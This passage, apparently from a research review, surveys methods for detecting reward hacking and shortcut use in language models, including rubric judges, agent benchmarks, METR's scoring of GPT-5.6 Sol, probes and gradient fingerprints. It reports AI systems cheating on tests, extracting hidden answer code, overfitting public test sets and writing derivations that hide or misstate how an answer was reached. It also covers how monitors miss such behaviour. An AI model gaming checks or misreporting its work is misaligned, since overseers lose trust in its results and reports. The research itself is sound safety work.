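All three methods assume that a model rarely commits to an answer early when it solves a problem without a shortcut. The ARC Easy results show that this assumption is often wrong, since the model almost never changed its answer after reasoning. Shen and colleagues also found easy problems on which the model committed early both with and without the hint.

The assumption fails completely for some tasks. In the shop's reviews, a model that reads competently and one that only looks for "refund" can both choose a label before writing a word. Both would score near 1 on TRACE, although only one uses the shortcut. Wang and colleagues accept that TRACE is meant for tasks on which a model has to reason to reach the answer. They saw models rely less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and on a type of logic puzzle, where guessing from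 the available options may be enough.

A model may also answer early because it memorized the problem and its solution during training. This is a shortcut on a test of reasoning, but a tester who searches the prompt for a cue won't find one.

TRACE accounts for problem difficulty by comparing a trained model with the same model before training. The untrained model earns rewards mainly on easy problems, so a trained model that answers harder problems even sooner looks suspicious. In the experiments, models trained without a flaw kept low scores. In principle, though, a model that had legitimately become much better at a task would also need less of its reasoning, which would raise its score. Some models also learn to keep writing long after they have found the answer, and this raises the score too. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this inflation on problems known to have no flaw, but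 they had not yet tried it. The comparison is also less sensitive if the untrained model already exploits the cue.

Some shortcuts require computation. When the experimenters disguised the answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, models took longer to learn the shortcut. They also had to write out the calculation, and the monitor reading their reasoning caught them more often. This fits Dhoot and colleagues' view that reasoning stays informative when using a cue requires computation. It also suggests using forced answers and a monitor together, since forced answers are best at finding shortcuts that need little computation, while a monitor is best at finding those that need more.

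A monitor can also help show whether the written reasoning is misleading when a model reaches its answer early. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compares the answer a model gives when forced to respond at each point with the answer a monitor can predict from the text so far. If the model has the answer at once and states it, the two will agree. If it could already answer but writes as though it were still working the problem out, the forced answer will match the final one before the monitor can predict it. That gap is better evidence of misleading reasoning than early commitment alone, but it doesn't identify a shortcut either. For example, a model that can recall a product from memory may still write out every step of the multiplication because the user asked for it.

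These methods also require written reasoning that testers can cut. In the code task that rewarded the word "else", Qwen2.5-1.5B stopped writing any reasoning, so the experimenters had to leave it out of that comparison. Outside testers have a similar problem with commercial models that show only a summary of their reasoning, because the testers can't cut the full text and make the model continue from there.

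Testers who do have access can remove much of the ambiguity by measuring when the model commits to an answer on counterfactual pairs, which present the same question with and without the cue. If a model commits after 70% of its reasoning without the cue and after 3% with it, the difficulty of the question can't explain the change. The tester can then remove the cue from the prompt, keep the reasoning that the model wrote with it, and force the answers again. If the early answers disappear, they came from the cue and not from the written reasoning.

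## Judging the method of solution as well as the answer

Researchers can mark a model's written solution as mathematics examiners usually do, giving credit for a correct answer only if the working supports it. Because they don't need to plant a cue, or to cut the model's reasoning short and make it continue, the method also works on commercial models, provided that someone can tell good working from bad.

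### Rubrics and markers

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam, using a rubric (a list of what earns marks) with four separate marks. These were for a correct answer, the presence of an explanation, reasoning equivalent to the reference solution, and reasoning that supported the answer given. The earlier triangle solution, which gives the third side as 16 and later adds 13 without comment, would earn the first two marks but not the last.

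Comparing solutions with a reference can penalize valid alternatives. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system that writes rubrics automatically, reports that adding criteria based on an expert's answer turned the expert's particular choices into requirements. Similarly, *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a language model marking students' proofs sometimes gave lower marks to students whose approach differed from the instructor's. Two human assistants agreed with each other on 87% of the marks for solution quality, while the model agreed with one on 67% and the other on 63%. The model often found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily than the assistants did.

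Most large studies use language models as markers and compare a sample of their marks with those of experts. For *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, researchers averaged the scores of three models and compared them with human scores on 800 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error ranged from 0.07 for numerical answers to 0.12 for qualitative conclusions. However, a marker that checked only the answer could also have a small average error if most responses were either right throughout or wrong throughout. A proper test of a marker therefore needs many solutions that reach a correct answer by a bad method.

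### What counts as an invalid route

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, collected such solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a solution a hack if it reaches the right answer but replaces the step that the problem was meant to test with a search, a guess or an unsupported claim. They ask three questions about each solution:

- Did the shortcut replace an essential step?
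- Did it bypass the ability under test, or was it another legitimate way of using that ability?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can therefore be acceptable in one solution and a hack in another. One model was asked to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it fitted and stopped, without calculating the percentage of metal in thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). On a similar problem, a model derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. Both models tested a remembered candidate, but only the second showed that its answer was the right one.

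Checking individual steps for errors is a poor substitute for these questions, because a model can guess and check without making a mistake. Ren and colleagues tried a step checker on solutions with correct answers, and it passed 15% of the hacks and reported errors in 53% of the acceptable solutions.

Their own judge is a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which see the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model judges its own solutions. In those cases, the other two must both call a solution a hack for it to count as one. To check the judge, PhD-level experts labeled 300 solutions, with one expert for each. On the 293 that the error figures cover, the results were:

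| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert called it a hack | 63 | 40 |
| Expert called it acceptable | 32 | 158 |

The judge agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, compared with 65% for a judge that passed everything. In chemistry, it agreed 64.9% of the time, slightly less than the 67% it would have scored by passing everything.

Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the judge missed 39% of hacks and wrongly flagged only 17% of acceptable solutions. But a judge with these error rates can overcount hacks when they are rare. If 10% of solutions were hacks, it would flag about 21%. Missed hacks outnumber false alarms only when the true rate is above about 30%. The sample used to measure the error rates also contained extra solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, which distorts both rates. When the researchers corrected for this, their estimates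 rose in all three subjects, which is better evidence of an undercount. But they made that correction for the earlier judge, so the final figures could be too high or too low.

### How often models took such routes

The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult expert-written questions. Part of this rise occurs because the results for the two harder sets include weaker models. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rise is smaller but still large, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 16.1% on Olympiad-level problems and 26.3% on HLE.

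These rates also include solutions with wrong answers, although a hack by definition has a right one. GPT-4.1 had 60.4% of its solutions flagged but answered only 10.1% of problems correctly. To find out how far hacks inflate accuracy, one needs two other figures:

share of credited answers flagged = correct answers with a flagged method ÷ all correct answers

derivation-adjusted accuracy = correct answers with an unflagged method ÷ all questions

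Across the eleven models, the first figure ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%. Six of them show how the adjustment works on the Olympiad-level and HLE problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of credited answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
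| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models but fell to third after the adjustment, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini. Gemini's position is uncertain because it was one of the three judges. Both of the other judges had to agree to flag a Gemini solution, while any two of the three could flag one from GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3.

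Models guessed formulas or answers much more often than they searched. In physics, 66% of hacks involved a guessed formula, and in chemistry 60% involved a guessed answer. Numerical search, enumeration and guessing from a pattern made up about a quarter of the hacks in mathematics and very few in the other subjects.

### Whether search is always illegitimate

One of the main examples in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* is a problem that asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it replaces the intended derivation. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the search proves its answer is correct, unlike the guess about thallium sulfate.

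An answer found by search should be enough for someone who only wants the answer. But search may defeat a benchmark meant to test number theory, just as the last-digit trick defeats a test of long multiplication. Such a benchmark should ask for a derivation. Ren and colleagues told the models to solve each problem step by step and show their full reasoning, but did not tell them they would lose marks for using search. Some of the flagged solutions may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of the instructions.

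The researchers also tried stating the rule. On 1,008 solutions to hard problems, they compared the ordinary prompt with several that discouraged shortcuts and let a model decline to answer:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Solutions flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Shortcuts banned, search allowed where it is the intended method | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
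| Model must first name its method, then mark any guessed steps | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Banning shortcuts should have raised derivation-adjusted accuracy if the models could have derived the answers they had reached by shortcuts. Accuracy by this measure barely changed under the milder prompt, which suggests that the models could not have derived most of these answers. On competition mathematics, though, another prompt raised it from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could probably have derived some of the shortcut answers there. The strictest prompt also reduced genuine derivations, lowering derivation-adjusted accuracy in physics from 26.7% to 20.9%.

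### How well models notice bad arguments

A judge has to recognize a bad argument even when it ends in the right answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* with 1,001 mathematics problems and solutions, most of them at school level. In each case, they kept the original answer but either removed a fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

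OpenAI's o1 detected the flaw in 25.2% of cases, GPT-5 in 51.6% and Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, in 83.4%. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also detected at least 97.4% of flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, so they seem to have missed the other flaws because those solutions ended in the right answer.

One circular solution to a problem about 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, asserted that a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" made the number of trucks 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with an equation the student had never written. A judge that can easily solve a problem may fill the gaps in a solution with its own working. Hiding the reference answer, as Ren and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this.

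Some of the low scores may reflect a disagreement about how strictly to grade. Models did worst on missing steps, and one such solution left out only the subtraction 40 − 15 = 25. The rubric penalized logical leaps, but none of its six worked examples gave a missing step as the reason for a low grade. The 195 human participants were close to chance on missing steps too. Overall, they noticed 74.5% of flaws, more than most of the models, although they graded only the easier problems.

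Models trained to score individual steps also did poorly, and the best noticed only 67.8% of the flaws. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model and expert marks for human solutions, describes two cases in which the judge identified the student's main error but still gave too high a score. These weaknesses matter wherever a model acts as judge, including when it decides whether a chain of thought discloses a hint.

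### Agents and optional shortcuts

An agent, a model that can run programs and act over many steps, leaves more evidence of its method than a written solution does. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to build programs that predict a value from a table of data. The agents could check their scores on a public test set, but the researchers also had a hidden one on which a planted shortcut no longer worked. The three tasks were:

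- **Repeated sources.** Each row comes from a source such as a user or device, and the same sources appear in the training and public test data. A program can look up a source's earlier values, but the hidden set contains new sources.
- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test row has almost identical rows in the training data with exactly the same target value. The hidden set has no such duplicates.
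- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%.

In the repeated-sources task, about 40% of the variation in the target comes from the features, 40% from an offset specific to each source and 20% from noise. A program that uses only the features, as intended, can explain only the first 40%. A program that also looks up the source recovers most of the offset, which makes its public score much better but doesn't help with new sources.

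Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labeled each run after seeing the agent's code, its record of experiments and its scores on both test sets. They classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% when the agent was Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% when it was Claude Opus 4.6. It was 82.5% for repeated sources, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the task with no signal. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. Each matched the human label on 19 of 25 cases with clear labels, which were chosen mainly because they were difficult.

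This rate covers more than deliberate cheating, because the researchers told the judges to include ordinary optimization that happened to overfit the public test. A standard method that predicts from the most similar training rows would exploit the near-duplicates even if the agent hadn't noticed them. Looking up a known source is also sensible when the same customers or devices will return, and the basic instructions left out the fact that the hidden set would contain new ones.

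The runs with an explicit rule are therefore stronger evidence. In half of all runs, Prasad and colleagues told the agents not to keep improvements that depended on duplicates, overlapping sources or similar shortcuts. This lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 improved by 24 points, but most of the other models changed little.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges had labeled as hacking. In 59.3% of these runs, the agent named the shortcut or questioned the validity of its method. Agents presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 42.7% of runs and explicitly questioned it in 16.6%. The paper also gives a figure of 92.4%, which includes general remarks about overfitting that don't show the agent had recognized the particular shortcut.

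The explicit rule changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. In 238 matched pairs where an agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule, agents explicitly questioned the shortcut 9.7% of the time without the rule and 26.5% of the time with it. Readers benefit when an agent admits that its method is invalid, but the agent may still use that method.

### Three scores for the same model

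METR (2026), an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, had to decide how to score cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup.

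METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The result depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
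| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have completed the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate substantially.

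Derivation-adjusted accuracy has a similar weakness because it also counts every hack as a failure. Ren and colleagues could at least see what happened when they banned shortcuts. Rerunning the affected software tasks with the bugs fixed would similarly show how many GPT-5.6 Sol could complete honestly.

### Invented derivations

A judge of written solutions can assess only the method the model wrote down. A model may find an answer by searching in reasoning the judge never sees, then write a respectable derivation for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, an explanation that would pass any rubric for addition, but researchers found a different method inside the model. For the same reason, monitors that read the model's reasoning in the TRACE experiments missed almost every hack in code.

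Penalizing shortcuts may also encourage models to hide them. Ren and colleagues let models decline to answer partly because they feared this, but a model can still claim to have done work that it hasn't. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and an early version of their judge accepted the claim. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

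## Evidence from inside the model

Because a written solution may not match how a model reached its answer, some researchers examine the computation itself. Their methods use a few basic tools:

- **Activations** are the numbers a model computes at each of its layers as it processes a text.
- A **probe** is a small classifier that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a review contains the word "refund".
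- **Activation patching** replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another, to see whether the output changes.
- A **gradient** shows how a tiny change to each of a model's adjustable numbers would affect a chosen result, such as the probability of a particular response.

### Reading a cue and using it

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a cue, but not that the answer depends on it. Suppose two simple models sort the online shop's reviews. Each stores one number that is 1 if the review contains "refund" and another that is 1 if it describes a fault. The first model answers "dissatisfied" when the refund number is 1, and the second does so when the fault number is 1. A probe can detect perfectly from either model's activations whether the review contains "refund", although only the first model uses that information to answer.

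A tester can tell the two models apart by changing the stored number. Suppose both models read "The lamp arrived cracked and I want a refund", and the tester sets the refund number to 0. The first model changes its answer to "satisfied", while the second still answers "dissatisfied".

A real model doesn't keep a cue in one labeled number, so the tester needs a counterfactual pair, here the original review with "refund" and a copy with "replacement" instead. They run the model on the copy, save the activations at one place, and insert them at the same place in the run on the original. If the answer moves towards the model's answer for the copy, it depends on what the model stores at that place.

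Patching every activation in a layer reproduces the other run from that point on, so the tester learns no more than from changing the input. Patching only a few activations can miss a cue that the model also stores elsewhere. Mixing activations from two texts may also produce a combination that never occurs naturally, so testers need controls, such as patching in activations from an unrelated text.

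Probes can mislead as well. Most of the shop's reviews that mention refunds are complaints, so a probe trained on ordinary reviews to detect the word "refund" may learn to detect complaints instead. Training it on equal numbers of complaints and positive reviews, with half of each containing the word, avoids this.

### Overlap between cue and task

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tries to infer from probes alone whether a cue affects the answer. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, and the list of weights defines a direction. Singh trains one probe to predict the correct label and another to predict the cue, then measures how closely their directions line up:

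overlap = |w₁ · w₂| ÷ (‖w₁‖ × ‖w₂‖)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two lists of weights. The overlap is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. For example, weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3) give 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The idea is that a cue pushes the model towards a label if its overlap is high, and is readable but mostly harmless if its overlap is low.

Singh trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with three cues. The first two were additions to a sentiment task. One put negative examples in capitals and positive ones in lower case, while the other began positive examples with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third was the familiar word overlap in natural language inference. When 99% of the training examples followed the cue, the gaps between accuracy with the cue and accuracy on test data where it no longer helped were:

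| Cue | Gap, Llama | Gap, Gemma | Overlap in Llama's later layers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 51 points | 39 points | 0.25–0.28 |
| Speaker label | 30 points | 15 points | 0.09–0.15 |
| Word overlap | 15 points | 11 points | 0.10–0.15 |

The capital letters had both the highest overlap and the largest gap. In Llama, however, the speaker label had about the same overlap as the word-overlap cue but twice the gap. Singh presents the speaker label as an example of a readable cue that does limited harm, which is hard to accept when the model lost 30 points. In a second set of runs with more training data, Llama's overlap for the speaker label was only 0.007, but the gap was still 14 points, close to the 15 points for the word-overlap cue. Low overlap is therefore not good evidence that a model ignores a cue.

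The directions may also be unreliable. In the sentiment tasks, Singh fitted and tested the probes on only 100 examples, and each example had more than a thousand activations. Many different directions can separate so few examples equally well.

Singh also added a penalty for overlap during training, which is closer to a causal test. Accuracy without the cue's help rose for capital letters and word overlap but not for the speaker label, as the theory predicts. However, all four improvements, across two models and two tasks, were exactly 10.0 points. The titles of the charts meant to show repeat runs also describe the variation as "illustrative". These results need replication before anyone relies on them.

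### Sensitivity to irrelevant physics

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) combines a probe with an intervention. Its benchmark, DECOY, contains 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one detail. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. The problem also gives the laboratory's floor area, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m² depending on the version. A computer algebra program checks that the detail can't change the correct answer.

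Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 36 J in all four versions, which is correct. But its probability for that answer was only about 36% as high with the largest floor area as with the smallest. The researchers measure this effect as:

sensitivity = the largest value of [ln p(correct answer, first version) − ln p(correct answer, another version)]

For the floor area, the value was 1.03. A family counted as sensitive if the value was at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32, but both models were sensitive on only 25. The biggest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the answer. In one problem with an answer of 6.928 N·m, an unrelated torque of 6.9 N·m produced a value of 10.03.

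Some of this sensitivity isn't shortcut use. In one type of family, the four versions give a necessary quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 200,000 mW, and converting it may make the problem harder. Qwen was sensitive on all five labeled families of this type, but they are a small part of the total. More importantly, a distracting number can lower a model's confidence even when the model solves the problem properly, so sensitivity to a detail doesn't establish that the model followed a shortcut.

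Mishra and colleagues then trained a probe to predict sensitivity from Qwen's activations before it answered. They compared it with other predictors using AUROC, here the chance that a random sensitive family gets a higher score than a random stable one:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe for whether Qwen will answer correctly | 0.766 |
| Probe for sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.727 |
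| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Words in the chain of thought | 0.599 |
| Language model as judge | 0.480 |

The sensitivity probe clearly outperformed the chain of thought and the judge. Its advantage over a simple uncertainty measure was only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so reading the activations may have added nothing. The researchers also chose the best of 28 layers without adjusting for that choice. They sensibly recommend comparing every probe with an uncertainty measure that takes little compute, using the same items.

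The probe in the table uses activations averaged over all four versions, but a tester who has all four can measure sensitivity directly instead of predicting it. A probe that uses activations from only one version is more useful, and it scored 0.747. Both probes seem to detect types of problem that tend to be sensitive, but they do poorly at detecting when an irrelevant number is close to the answer.

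Another probe, meant to identify which value of the irrelevant detail a prompt contained, scored 0.532, close to chance, even though the detail clearly affected the model's confidence. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a cue has no effect on the model, since the model may store the cue in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

For the causal test, the researchers disabled four of Qwen's attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. They used 20 strongly sensitive families and calculated:

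recovery = (sensitivity before − sensitivity after) ÷ sensitivity before

A recovery of 1 means that the effect disappears. The average was 1.87, so the intervention reversed the effect. For example, a drop of 2.0 would become a rise of 1.74. Random changes of the same size gave a recovery of only 0.02, and accuracy on other problems hardly changed. This is good evidence that these heads help produce the effect. The result isn't entirely specific, however, because patching in activations from a stable problem that also contained an irrelevant detail gave a recovery of 0.59, about a third of the effect of the most important head.

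### Comparing the answer with the explanation

Patching can also test explanations. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) use it to find what drives a model's answer and what drives its explanation, then measure how well the two patterns agree. They call this agreement causal faithfulness.

The shop can illustrate the idea. Suppose a tester patches the activations for three parts of a complaint and records how much each one affects the answer and two possible explanations (the numbers are invented):

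| Part of the review | Effect on the answer | Effect on explanation A | Effect on explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| "cracked" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "nobody answers my emails" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The formula for comparing probe directions also works for the patterns. Explanation A scores 0.23, because the model based it on parts of the review that hardly affected the answer. Explanation B scores almost exactly 1.

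Yeo and colleagues tested models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Models with alignment tuning, which trains a model to behave as its developers intend, tended to give more faithful and more plausible explanations. The researchers also argue that tests that insert words or falsify reasoning can create unnatural text that the model would never normally receive, and that their method avoids this problem.

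*Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* objects that such methods find which parts of a model contribute to the answer and the explanation without analyzing what those parts represent. As a result, they can give a high score to an explanation that hides a shortcut. Suppose Explanation B mentions only the cracked lamp, but the word "refund" led the model to choose "dissatisfied" and then pick out complaints to cite. The word would have a large effect on both the answer and the explanation, so the score would be high even though the explanation leaves out the cue. A low score is therefore a useful warning, but a high score shows only that the answer and the explanation have similar causes, which the explanation may not disclose.

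### Gradient fingerprints

All the methods so far need a particular cue or explanation to examine. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, instead look for groups of responses that seem to come from different kinds of computation. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

1. Take a prompt and the model's full response, and calculate the loss, which is lower the more probable the model finds the response: loss = −Σ ln p(token | prompt and earlier tokens).
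2. Add small sets of adjustable numbers to the five layers that change the activations most, and calculate the gradient of the loss for those numbers. This gives the direction in which the model would have to change to make the response more likely.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers and scale it to a length of 1. The result is the response's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two groups by similarity.
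5. Have an expert read the 16 responses nearest the center of each group and decide which group contains the shortcuts.

Each response then gets a score based on its squared distances, d, from the two centers:

score = e^(−d to shortcut center) ÷ (e^(−d to shortcut center) + e^(−d to honest center))

If the distances are 0.2 from the shortcut center and 0.9 from the honest one, the score is 0.67.

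The experiments used small Qwen models and two of the flaws from the TRACE experiments, in which the answer was planted in the math and code prompts. They also included logic questions from law school admission tests, where a model can earn the reward by guessing among the options. In code and logic, GRIFT had an F1 of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. A monitor that read the responses scored about 0.1 in code and 0.4 in logic.

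The comparison slightly favors GRIFT, because only GRIFT had an expert's help, which covered 32 responses. The expert was GPT-5.3, while the monitor was a smaller Qwen model. For logic problems, GPT-5 assigned the reference labels by judging the written reasoning, so an ordinary reasoning mistake could be labeled a shortcut.

The math results changed as training went on and the shortcut took over:

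| Training step | GRIFT | Grouping by activations | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

By step 20, 92% of responses used the shortcut. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the collapse to the grouping step, which tends to make groups of similar size even when almost all responses are of one kind.

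These F1 scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether they measure how well GRIFT finds shortcuts or honest responses. If they are for shortcuts, labeling every response a shortcut at step 20 would have scored 0.96. A score of 0.16 makes more sense if it is for honest responses, but then the early results look weaker. In one breakdown of responses from step 5, 261 of 370 were honest, so labeling everything honest would have scored 0.83, higher than GRIFT's 0.77.

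The groups provide better evidence. When the experimenters tested code responses with wrong hints, 55 to 59% of those in the "honest" group were honest, compared with about 9% in the other. In most of these checks, though, the expert had judged all 16 responses nearest the honest group's center to be honest. The fingerprints separated the groups, but reading the text made the "honest" group seem far more honest than it was.

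Using GRIFT to choose responses for further training also improved accuracy without the shortcut. In math, this accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1% with GRIFT, compared with 35.0% with TRACE and 32.0% with a random choice. In code, it rose from 19.6% to 23.3% with GRIFT but fell to 15.4% with TRACE. Accuracy with GRIFT was still well below that of a model trained on clean data from the start, which reached 48.4% in math and 36.5% in code.

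### When a shortcut looks like knowledge

Many developers hope to catch false answers by checking whether a model is uncertain or by training a probe to recognize falsehood. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested whether these methods still work when the model has learned a shortcut. They invented 20,000 people with six facts each, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each fact with probability ρ, and otherwise the fact was random.

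The experimenters trained small models from scratch on half the people and further trained an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on similar data. They tried several detectors, including measures of uncertainty and a linear probe on the layer that had worked best in training. Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but performance fell sharply as surnames became more informative. At ρ = 0.9, most detectors were no longer reasonably precise.

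The likely reason is that a model that has memorized nothing about a person and has no other cue must guess, so its confidence is low. When the surname strongly suggests a city, the model can answer as confidently as it would for someone it had memorized. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well when the link between surname and city was stronger, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better.

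A mathematical argument supports this explanation for confidence-based detectors. In a simplified problem with two labels, +1 and −1, suppose a cue predicts the label 99% of the time. When the cue points to +1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Under certain conditions, a learner that memorizes its training data and still generalizes well will provably give outputs with a magnitude of nearly 0.98 or more for new examples with the cue. A detector that accepts any output whose magnitude is above a fixed threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept them. The proof covers a type of regression that resembles very wide neural networks, so it doesn't show that language models must behave this way.

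To test models in ordinary use, the researchers asked them factual questions and measured how often the things named in the question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. With GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, all the detectors got worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance when it was highest. This evidence is weaker because two things may often appear together for good reason, and the overlap doesn't show that the model relied on the association.

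These detectors were designed to detect false answers, not shortcuts behind correct ones, and a probe trained to detect reliance on surnames might have done better. The study still gives an important reason not to treat a model's confidence as a sign that its answer is based on knowledge. ConfLens, which measures a model's uncertainty after each reasoning step, seems to be a better starting point for detecting shortcuts. It treats early confidence as a warning sign, whereas these detectors treat confidence as reassuring.

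### Access, labels and transfer

All these methods require access to a model's activations or weights, which outside testers don't have for most commercial models. When Wang, Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5, they could only ask how confident it was and check whether it repeated its answers.

Most methods also need labeled examples. Singh's probes require labels showing which examples contain the cue, and the researchers trained the physics probe on families they had already tested for sensitivity. GRIFT needs far fewer labels, but it requires a batch of responses in which honest solutions and shortcuts are both common. It is also slow, taking about 2.8 minutes per response in the experimenters' own measurements.

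Most of the evidence comes from small models. The overlap study used models with about a billion parameters, GRIFT used models with up to 4 billion, and the successful intervention on physics problems used one model with 7 billion. Larger models may store cues differently, and the same layers or components may not matter in them.

The physics study gives the clearest reasons to doubt that a probe will work on a new cue. The probe directions for irrelevant variables and for distracting numbers in the same units as the answer were almost at right angles (cosine 0.018), so a probe trained on one would probably be of little use for the other. A separate probe, which read layer 16 instead of layer 18, scored 0.820 on 15 new families, but those families mixed two types of cue that differed in how often they produced sensitivity. Within each type, the probe scored about 0.67 to 0.69. In a test that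 held out whole areas of physics, the score was 0.750, but probes trained on shuffled labels did at least as well 37% of the time.

Disabling attention heads chosen by the same procedure had no reliable effect in two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers tested only some locations, so the relevant components may lie elsewhere. A tester would have to search for them again in each new model.

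## Checking the metrics against known shortcuts

Different metrics often give different verdicts on the same explanation. Zaman and Srivastava found that in some models, other metrics judged more than half of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test to be faithful. Unless the metrics measure different things, some of these verdicts must be wrong, but nobody can tell which without knowing what produced the answers. To check a metric, researchers need cases in which they know the cause, and they have several ways of trying to get them:

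| Approach | What the tester learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on data in which a planted token fixes the label | Which words decide the answer | The shortcut is unusually simple and strong |
| Edit a fact that the model uses | Which of two reasons belongs to the model | The edit may fail |
| Change a planted hint and run the model again, as in the TRACE experiments | Whether the answer follows the hint | A wrong hint can mislead a model that didn't need one |
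| Generate texts or tasks by fixed rules | What differs between two texts, or which steps led to an answer | The material is artificial |
| Ask experts to label explanations | How the explanation reads | The cause remains unknown |

### Planting a token that fixes the label

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first careful checks of methods that score each word of a text by its importance to a model's answer. These methods can contradict one another. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, they applied four of them to the same model and the same sentence from a film review. One gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model was reacting to famous names would not know which method to trust.

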